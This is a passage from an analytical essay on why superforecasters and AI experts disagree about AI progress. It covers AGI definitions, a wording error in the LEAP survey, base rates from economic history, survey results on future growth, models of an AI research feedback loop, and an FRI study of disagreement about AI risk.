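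Later writers have not always kept the pilot's question distinct from others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters gave an "8–20% chance" of the growth rate tripling, which makes the two groups' medians look like one range. It then cites a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts are about different events. An AI system could build its successor without tripling the rate of progress if a shortage of chips held the work back, and progress could triple while people still directed the research. One person could consistently hold both forecasts, so the difference between them does not by itself show that opinion moved from 20 per cent to 60.

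### What counts as AGI

People who know where the concept of effective compute came from can more easily connect threefold acceleration to AGI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the concept in a 2020 report that forecast AGI from the compute needed to train something like a human brain. She converted expected algorithmic improvements into an equivalent amount of extra compute and arrived at a median date of 2050. Later models, including GATE, estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from automating 20 per cent of research tasks to automating all of them. In models like these, a large enough rise in effective compute leads to full automation. AI forecasters probably had this connection in mind, and superforecasters had less reason to.

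People also disagree about what AGI is. In the XPT, the test was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, so participants had to predict one philosopher's opinion as well as the progress of AI. LEAP instead has its panel vote on whether AI meets written criteria. These cap the cost and require AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that mastered all office work except auditing would fail.

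In a footnote to its article on the results, the Forecasting Research Institute described AGI more loosely, as a commercial system that does better than the best people at nearly all non-physical work. A system that translated better than nine translators in ten, but worse than the best, would meet the main definition for that occupation but not the footnote's. The footnote also covers a system that beats the best people at almost everything but costs twenty times as much, which the main definition excludes. The slip probably had little effect on the forecasts, since the survey question used the full criteria, but it could easily mislead readers about what the panel had predicted.

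Such differences can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. Asking the question differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts differed by fourteen years on "advanced AI". The inconsistent answers about "transformative AI" in the XPT's follow-up survey suggest that a label can also change answers.

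A clear definition did not bring the two groups together in 2022. The XPT listed concrete tests for "advanced AI", and the experts still expected it much earlier than the superforecasters did. The gap on AGI was wide in the XPT, where the test was Bostrom's opinion, and nearly vanished under LEAP's detailed criteria. That comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because LEAP asked different experts more than three years later. Sarma and colleagues judge that unclear definitions cause some of the disagreement about AGI but not all of it. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

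### Predicting what a panel will say

LEAP's best-known wording problem is in a question about three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

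A share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that she will win. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that FRI had mixed up three questions. The survey had asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" progress. The main text of FRI's report gave the answers as the chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described them as the chance that panellists would choose "rapid".

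A panellist's answer can vary a lot depending on how the question is scored and how she reads it. Suppose Ruth, a panellist, thinks rapid progress is 23 per cent likely. She expects 85 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35 per cent. According to titotal, FRI scores this question by squared error, which rewards predicting the average, so her best answer is 35. If FRI scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20, the share she expects in the more likely case. If she misread the question as asking for her own probability of rapid progress, she would write 23.

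Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and the question and its scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages. titotal thought it likely that many respondents had simply given the probability of rapid progress. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had made this mistake. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23 per cent is hard to interpret.

FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, arguing that it can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger of FRI added that the question separates respondents' own fixed opinions from their view of the group. Someone who would call any outcome "rapid" can still predict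 what his colleagues will choose.

titotal accepted the case for questions that FRI can score, but replied that a single answer cannot separate a view about AI from a view about the panel. A forecast of 50 per cent could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is an even chance and trusts the panel to recognise it. It could also come from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding questions about the panel that FRI could score, which would meet both aims for the price of a slightly longer survey. Karger objected that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that a flaw in one of eighteen questions did not invalidate the rest, but considered this one important because few of the others dealt with AI progress as a whole.

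Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, so even a respondent who chose the lowest option seemed to be predicting considerable progress. FRI replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered slower worlds, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Two respondents who agreed about 2030 could therefore choose different scenarios because they disagreed about what AI could do in 2025.

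None of this readily explains why superforecasters give lower numbers. Mathers's mistake shows that superforecasters could misread the question too. If they misread it less often than experts, perhaps because they have more experience with scoring rules, that would usually raise their figures. For example, Ruth's best answer to the actual question was 35 per cent, above the 23 per cent she believed.

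### Questions with little room for interpretation

Wording is probably not the main cause of the gap, because the gap often persists on questions about things that people routinely count. Experts' median forecast for the driverless share of ride-hailing trips in 2030 was two and a half times the superforecasters'. In the XPT, climate experts' median forecast for carbon capture, in tonnes, was nearly twice the superforecasters'. The gap between superforecasters and AI specialists on world output, which is also a measured quantity, shrank sharply after the tournament although FRI had not changed the question.

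Wording probably matters most for AGI. Definitions alone can shift a forecast date by decades, and the experts in the pilot took one condition to describe AGI, while some superforecasters read it differently. Wording matters much less for the speed of AI research. In METR's pilot, the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5 when both assumed the same AI abilities. Different readings of "threefold acceleration" can therefore explain at most a small part of the gap, though eighteen people may be too few to support any estimate. The disagreement about energy consumption has little to do with wording. World energy use has never doubled or halved in a single year, and the two groups drew very different conclusions about whether AI could make it do so.

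## Base rates from economic history and forecasts of growth

World output has never risen by 15 per cent in a year, and the American economy has recently grown by about 2.4 per cent. A forecaster who starts from base rates like these will assign a low probability to any break from the pattern, even if AI impresses her. Many superforecasters learned to start this way in the Good Judgment Project. This could explain why they forecast slower growth than domain experts do, but only if history supports a forecast of steady growth and domain experts give that history less weight.

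### Counting decades

A forecaster taking an outside view of growth chooses a reference class, counts how often the event occurred in it, and adjusts for whatever makes the present case different. For the XPT's question about growth of more than 15 per cent in a year, the reference class could be the decades since 1870. None of the fifteen complete decades since then included such a year.

Explosive growth has occurred in 0 out of 15 decades, but treating that frequency as its probability would make it impossible, which is too strong because unprecedented events do happen. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if an event has occurred s times in n trials, its chance in the next trial is (s + 1) / (n + 2). With s = 0 and n = 15, the rule gives explosive growth a 1/17 chance, or about 6 per cent, in the next decade.

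The rule assumes at the start that the event's unknown chance per decade, p, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The probability of fifteen decades in a row without the event is (1 − p)¹⁵, so the record makes high values of p unlikely. The forecast is the average of p weighted by that probability, which is the integral of p(1 − p)¹⁵ divided by the integral of (1 − p)¹⁵, both taken from 0 to 1. This is 1/272 divided by 1/16, or 1/17.

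A forecaster can then adjust this base rate for evidence about AI. A 1/17 chance is odds of 1 to 16. If she thinks recent AI progress is three times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that is not, her odds become 3 to 16, or about 16 per cent. Someone who starts from the same base rate but doesn't see AI progress as evidence for explosive growth stays at about 6 per cent.

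Over longer periods the rule gives surprisingly high probabilities. After n decades without explosive growth, the chance of at least one explosive decade in the next m is m / (n + m + 1). Nearly eight decades remained before 2100 when FRI ran the XPT, so with n = 15 the rule gives about 8/24, or one in three. Experts said 19 per cent and superforecasters said 2.75 per cent, so superforecasters cannot have got their number from this rule alone.

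The forecasters may have used a finer reference class. A forecaster who looked at twenty countries separately and found no case of such growth in 300 country-decades would estimate a probability of 1/302, although these are far from 300 independent trials because countries share technologies and slumps. Or the forecasters may have considered what such growth would physically require, in which case their low estimate came partly from an inside view.

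### The record since farming

Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago. If none of the roughly 1,000 decades since then had explosive growth, Laplace's rule gives a 1/1,002 chance, or about 0.1%, that the next one will. But growth rates have risen enormously over those 10,000 years, and that rise is the main evidence that growth might explode. Counting decades ignores it by assuming that explosive growth was as likely in an early farming decade as in an industrial one.

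In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided economic history into three eras, hunting, farming and industry, and found that each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If another era followed the pattern, the world economy would double in days or weeks. Hanson wrote that the record only weakly suggests such a change within a century, and he was right to be cautious because the pattern rests on two transitions. Laplace's rule can also be used to estimate the chance that a faster era will replace the present one. Since this happened to both completed eras, the rule gives a chance of 3/4, but it doesn't provide a date.

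In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a single equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, a larger economy also grows faster. For example, if output took 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, output would double infinitely many times within 2,000 years. Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity around 2047. No real economy can do that, so the model must break down somewhere. He concluded, more modestly, that steady growth is not a safe default assumption over the long run.

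The long record has serious weaknesses. Output figures from before about 1800 are mostly guesses based on population estimates. World growth has also fallen behind Roodman's curve since the 1970s, and the likely reason matters for AI. For most of history, more people produced more inventions, which increased the food supply and allowed the population to grow further. This loop stopped when richer families began to have fewer children.

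Tom Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that AI could restart the feedback loop between output and ideas. Economies once turned more food into more people, who produced more ideas. An economy that can turn output into more AI workers would likewise have more minds producing ideas every year. Davidson considered growth of about 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. This loop is wider than the research feedback loop inside AI laboratories because it runs through the whole economy. Karger and colleagues report that the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

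### Steady growth through electricity and computers

Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) shows that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for a century and a half. Electric power, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during that time, and none of them raised the growth rate for long. The computing boom of the late 1990s added perhaps 0.65 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and machines do not explain, but the boost faded.

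Those inventions may still have been important. Useful ideas have become harder to find, and the United States has employed more and more researchers to keep growth at 2 per cent. Without computers, growth might have fallen. AI could likewise be a very important invention that mainly keeps growth from slowing.

The choice of base rate depends partly on whether AI can generate ideas, which electricity could not. If AI is a tool that makes workers more productive, the last 150 years are the right reference class and 2 per cent annual growth is a sensible starting point. If it can replace workers and researchers generally, a better comparison is the long period when a larger population meant faster invention. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel took a position between these in *AI and Growth* (2024). They estimated that AI could add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, but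 thought the boost would probably be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

The right historical comparison depends on what AI will be able to do, so forecasters cannot choose it from history alone. A forecaster who says she is "just using base rates" has already made an assumption about AI's capabilities, even if she doesn't realize it.

### The 2026 survey

Karger and colleagues give the best evidence on which parts of economic history forecasters use, because they asked superforecasters, AI experts and economists the same questions about growth and collected their reasons. They invited 4,866 experts, and their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

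Respondents first gave the chance that a panel of experts would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, which are similar to LEAP's scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer outperforms AI, and robots can work in any home or factory.

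They then forecast average annual growth for 2025–29 and 2045–49, both overall and under each scenario. Karger and colleagues combine the AI company staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts" in most of their analyses, so the middle column below covers both groups. The table shows average probabilities and median growth rates.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
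| Chance of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Growth 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth 2025–29, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Growth 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth 2045–49, if slow | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Growth 2045–49, if moderate | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
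| Growth 2045–49, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

The public's median for 2025–29 was 2.4 per cent.

*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters, reports that superforecasters gave slow progress a 45 per cent chance while the other groups gave 38 to 41. Those figures are correct as averages, with the public at 40.8, but the medians were 40.5 per cent for superforecasters, 38.3 for economists, and 30 for both AI experts and the public. The typical superforecaster was therefore very close to the typical economist and gave slow progress about ten points more probability than the typical AI expert did. A few strong sceptics raised the superforecasters' average.

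#### What 2.5 per cent means

The 2.5 per cent growth forecast is probably based to some extent on the recent average, but it is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight ranged from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent. The two official projections available for 2045–49 were 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. An ageing population slows growth, so even holding it at 2.5 per cent would take something new.

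Superforecasters expected growth of 2.2 per cent in 2045–49 even in the slow scenario. This suggests that they started from the recent past and gave less weight to demography than the official forecasters did, rather than adding almost a point for AI. If so, the base rate raised their forecasts.

The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are high by ordinary standards. US growth last averaged more than 3.5 per cent over a ten-year period in 1992–2001, and it averaged about 4.1 per cent in the boom of 1951–73. The superforecasters' mid-century forecast of 4.0 per cent would roughly match that boom, while the AI experts' 5.3 per cent would exceed it but remain far below 30 per cent.

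The medians also don't show how widely the AI experts' forecasts varied. In the rapid scenario, the top quarter of AI experts expected growth of at least 10 per cent in 2045–49, compared with at least 5 per cent for the top quarter of superforecasters. The two medians are uncertain because only 47 AI experts and 35 superforecasters answered. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 3.5 to 7.0 per cent for the experts and from 2.8 to 5.0 per cent for the superforecasters.

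A larger sample gave similar results. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave a shorter version of the survey to 126 AI experts, 51 computer scientists, 54 economists and 54 superforecasters on LEAP's panel. Their median forecasts of growth in 2050 if AI progress was rapid were 6.0 per cent for AI experts, 5.5 for computer scientists, 4.0 for economists and 3.4 for superforecasters. The groups' disagreement about the probability of slow progress had almost disappeared by then, with medians of 26 per cent for superforecasters, 25 for economists and 20 for AI experts. In LEAP's tenth wave, that summer, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent in 2050 if progress was rapid, and saw a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 per cent.

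### Adoption lags and bottlenecks

The economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason growth would stay within its historical range even with AI that outdoes people at most tasks. One noted that the median manufacturer took fifty years to switch to electricity. A factory built around a single steam engine gained little from electric motors until its owner had rearranged the machines, and often the whole building. Another economist expected AI to spread faster than earlier inventions because most firms can rent it over the internet without building anything.

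Official statistics may also show the benefits late. Suppose a firm pays twenty people to spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI. Their wages count as a cost, but the new procedures do not count as output, so measured productivity falls. Once the procedures start to save work, measured productivity rises by more than current inputs can explain. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve, and several respondents used it to justify low forecasts for 2030 and higher ones for 2050.

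Bottlenecks would limit growth even if every firm adopted AI at once. A house might take 100 hours of work, 60 on design and paperwork and 40 on the building site. If AI did all the design and paperwork, people would still have to do the 40 hours on site. Output per hour would rise to two and a half times its original level and then stop rising. Spread over twenty years, that is growth of about 4.7 per cent a year. To keep growth high after that, AI would have to do the site work too. The same applies to chips, power stations and data centres, which respondents expected to cap growth however quickly AI's abilities improved.

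Economists' estimates of how much these frictions matter differ by more than a factor of ten. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) puts the near-term gain at about 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year, mainly because he thinks most of the tasks AI can affect have little value or are ones it cannot yet do reliably. Aghion and Bunel's range starts at seven times that figure.

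Bayesian Investor thinks the lags are a poor guide beyond the next few years. An existing firm takes time to reorganise, but an AI able to run most of a company could start a new one with no old habits and little need to hire. Factories can often expand by well over 20 per cent a year, so if robots do the work, growth might depend mainly on how fast people and machines can build more robots. He forecast annual growth of 32 per cent for 2030–50, with a 10 per cent chance that it would be below 11 per cent.

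His argument implies that forecasters should agree about 2030 and diverge later, and they did. Superforecasters and AI experts both expected growth of 3.7 per cent in 2025–29 if progress was rapid, but their forecasts for 2045–49 were more than a percentage point apart. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly about whether the usual lags will still apply in the 2040s, though it does not show that he is right about growth.

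Superforecasters also expected much less use of AI at work. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast for 2050 was that generative AI would assist with 33 per cent of working hours, compared with 62 per cent for economists and 60 per cent for AI experts. Yet the superforecasters' growth forecast was no lower than the economists'. Some superforecasters may have pictured AI doing whole jobs alone rather than assisting workers, or their two forecasts may be inconsistent.

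### Is the disagreement about pace or effects?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. They used the law of total variance. If Y is growth and R is the scenario, then

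Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R)] + Var(E[Y | R]).

The first term on the right is the average spread of growth within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. If growth were always 8 per cent with rapid AI progress and 2 per cent without it, all the variance would lie between scenarios. It would all lie within scenarios if growth ranged from 1 to 5 per cent regardless of AI progress.

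Karger and colleagues then split each term further into the uncertainty individual forecasters express and the disagreement among them. The shares for the survey's 2025–29 growth forecasts follow.

| Share of total variance | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 79.7% | 83.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
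| Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' chances | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for 16.1 per cent of the variance, compared with 0.3 per cent for disagreement about which scenario will occur.

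The 0.3 per cent depends on how much the forecasters think AI affects growth, so it is easy to read too much into it. Disagreement about the pace of AI contributes variance equal to the variance of their probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the difference in growth between rapid progress and the other scenarios. Economists thought rapid progress would raise growth by only about a point. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 per cent or less and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more, but with one point of growth at stake, that gap of 13 percentage points shifts a forecast by just 0.13 points. If they had all expected rapid progress to add ten points, the same disagreement about pace would have contributed a hundred times as much variance.

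The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. It therefore counts disagreement over slow versus moderate progress as disagreement about effects. Economists differed widely on the probability of slow progress, with the middle half of estimates running from 17 to 60 per cent. But they expected growth to differ by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so correcting for this would probably shift no more than a few percentage points of the variance, and the finding that economists disagree mainly about effects would still hold.

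Bayesian Investor's objection is stronger for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the following twenty years open. He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, so the choice of scenario changed his expected date by only a couple of years. If two people both assume moderate progress to 2030 but give different growth rates for 2050, they may be disagreeing about AI in the 2040s, but the method counts this as a disagreement about economics.

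#### From individuals to groups

Karger and colleagues calculated these shares separately within each group, so measuring the gap between superforecasters and AI experts requires a separate calculation. Economists, for example, could disagree among themselves about effects but differ from another group only about pace. The numbers here are invented.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall |
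|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 5% | 2.2% | 2.76% |
| Group B | 10% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.33% |

The groups' forecasts are 0.43 points apart. If Group B adopted only Group A's 20 per cent chance of rapid progress, its forecast would rise by 0.13 points, to 2.46. Adopting the 5 per cent growth rate as well would add the other 0.30. In the opposite order, the growth rate adds 0.15 and the chance adds 0.28. The order matters because a higher chance of rapid progress raises a forecast more when the growth expected from that progress is higher. Averaging the two orders attributes about 0.21 points of the gap to the difference in chances and 0.22 to the difference in growth rates.

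The survey's published figures for 2045–49 split the gap much less evenly. Weighting each group's growth rates by the probabilities it gave to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress produces 3.7 per cent for AI experts and 2.6 for superforecasters. By the same averaging method, differences in the probabilities account for about 0.1 percentage points of the gap, and differences in the growth rates for about 1.0. This is rough, since it mixes averages with medians, and the groups' actual overall forecasts were only half a point apart. Bayesian Investor's objection also applies fully here. AI experts expected 4.0 per cent growth in the moderate scenario and superforecasters 2.6, and some of that difference surely reflects different views of how much further AI will advance after 2030. But the calculation does rule out different expectations about AI in 2030 as the main reason the groups disagree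 about mid-century growth.

### Do superforecasters rely on base rates more than others?

The written reasons are the most direct evidence. Karger and colleagues used a language model to label and count the arguments in each answer. Historical growth trends were the leading consideration only for superforecasters. The same was true in forecasts of total factor productivity, where AI policy researchers emphasized past trends least.

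Historical trends were also among the themes economists mentioned most often, so the difference is one of degree. Karger and colleagues report that some economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed country had sustained it. The survey's design may have pushed everyone towards historical trends. Its forecasting page displayed past growth prominently, and the researchers suspect that respondents relied on it too heavily. This could help explain why all the groups' forecasts were so close to 2.5 per cent.

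Relying on history does not always lead to a low forecast, and two cases show that the choice of reference class can matter more than whether a forecaster uses one. One superforecaster took the American boom of 1949–69 as a reference class, put its growth at 5.3 per cent a year, and used that figure for mid-century growth after slow progress. The forecaster then multiplied it by one and a half to reflect cheap automation, and arrived at 8 per cent overall. Bayesian Investor cites Hanson's eras as one of his models, so his 32 per cent also rests partly on the historical record. He complains that the others anchored on "the most salient historical base rates", meaning the recent ones. He is not typical, since no other superforecaster in the survey gave rapid progress as high a chance as he did.

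The superforecasters' growth forecasts fit well with a base rate drawn from recent history. Economists gave the same overall medians as superforecasters for both dates and, in the main survey, a lower median for mid-century growth after rapid AI progress. Both groups forecast noticeably less growth than the AI experts for the 2040s, but hardly any less before 2030. Base rates therefore help explain why superforecasters expect less growth than people who work on AI, but economists reason in much the same way without a record in forecasting tournaments. If FRI had recruited only economists as its domain experts, there would have been almost no gap in growth forecasts.

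## Doubt about sudden change and about long chains of argument

Growth has been steady for 150 years, but many AI specialists think they have a good argument that the pattern will break. They expect AI to take over AI research and produce better AI, which would then do the research faster still. Superforecasters who debated AI with specialists in 2023 could summarise arguments of this kind well, but gave them little weight. They doubted that the world changes so suddenly, and they distrusted arguments that require many steps to all be true.

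### The research feedback loop

The argument has prominent supporters. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the loop could compress years of AI progress into months. The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

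The new workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the time a person would need for a day's work. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

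Twenty million researchers would not necessarily speed up progress, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A simple model weighs the two effects against each other:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of AI software, meaning how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves.

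Once AI does all the research, research effort (E) rises in proportion to the software level (A), because doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values, each doubling of the software level multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The table compares their case with an invented one in which λ is 0.80 and β is 1.00.

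| | λ/β = 1.39 | λ/β = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 75 months |
| Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times as high | 0.3 times as high |

In the first case, progress is more than ten times as fast after about a year and a half. In the second, the same amount of progress takes over six years, and the pace is slower at the end than at the start.

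The evidence does not rule out either case. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of λ/β ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three fields the 90 per cent range extended below 0.8. Their data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true ratio lower. Chan and colleagues note that the ratio could also be higher, because most estimates leave out gains from post-training.

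The value of 1.40 for λ looks too high. It implies that doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2.6, as if researchers became more productive as their number grew. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that λ is at most 1, because some effort is wasted when people work in parallel. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, the ratio of λ to β stays the same, but a tenfold speedup takes 23 months. If λ is 1 and β remains 1.01, there is no speedup.

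No one, including those who believe in the loop, thinks the model holds indefinitely. In the faster case, the doublings get so short that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, which is impossible. The model does not show where the loop would stop.

### When experiments run short

The simple model leaves out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. If a laboratory with a hundred researchers has enough chips for a hundred experiments a week, adding a million AI researchers but no chips would not let it run more experiments of the same size. The new researchers could choose experiments more carefully or design smaller ones, but at some point more thinking might stop helping.

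The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If the elasticity between research labour and computing power is above 1, more research labour can make up for scarce computing power, and the loop speeds up whenever λ/β is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort is limited however many AI researchers there are, and progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

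Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from what AI companies bought. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that responds by using far more computing power per employee can presumably substitute one for the other. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they got an elasticity of 2.58, well above the level needed for the loop.

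They then counted experiments at close to the scale of the company's largest models, because results from a small model may reveal little about a large one. These experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

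The data give little basis for choosing between the two results. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power most companies had used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption determines in advance how many full-size experiments each company could run, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

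Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and list other things that could slow the loop. AI systems may run out of useful training data, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. A forecaster who knows this literature well could still reasonably doubt that the loop will run.

### How a chain of steps loses probability

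Suppose a sceptic lists five conditions for AI to make AI research much faster. AI must become able to do nearly all of the research. Companies must trust it with the work. The ratio λ/β must stay above 1. There must be enough chips for experiments. Slow training runs or a few remaining human tasks must not limit the speed of the research. She thinks each condition is 80 per cent likely to hold if the earlier ones do, so her probability for all five is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

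Small disagreements about each step in a long argument can produce a large disagreement about its conclusion. If an argument has five steps, the conclusion has a 59 per cent chance when each step is 90 per cent likely, but only a 17 per cent chance when each is 70 per cent likely. In METR's pilot, experts gave threefold acceleration a 20 per cent chance and superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. If that outcome depended on five equally likely steps, these forecasts would correspond to about 72 and 60 per cent a step. Two people could differ by that much on each step without noticing any important disagreement.

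One reply is that several routes may lead to the same result. If AI cannot speed up research through software alone, it might do so by designing better chips or running robots that build more of them. Suppose the software route has a 33 per cent chance of working and the hardware route 20 per cent. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.67 × 0.80, or 46 per cent. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because both routes need very capable AI and would tend to fail together.

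Splitting a claim into steps can also understate its probability. People are reluctant to say 99 per cent, so they may give a nearly certain step 95. If they divide that step into five smaller ones and give each 95, the combined probability falls to 77 per cent. People may also forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps are true. If AI can already do nearly all AI research, progress has been faster than many expected, which should raise the estimates for some later steps.

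These replies weaken the sceptic's calculation, but they do not show that its answer is too low, because she may also have left out necessary steps, and adding those would lower it. The method is most useful for finding which step two people disagree about, and FRI tried something similar with real forecasters.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the two sides "skeptics" and "concerned" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All of them had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers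 and generalists who knew the subject well, and staff of the study's funder had suggested many of them.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. Most sceptics also questioned AI risk experts in three seminars.

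FRI asked everyone to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI asked participants to answer 33 of them in about ten minutes each and to spend about an hour on four more detailed ones.

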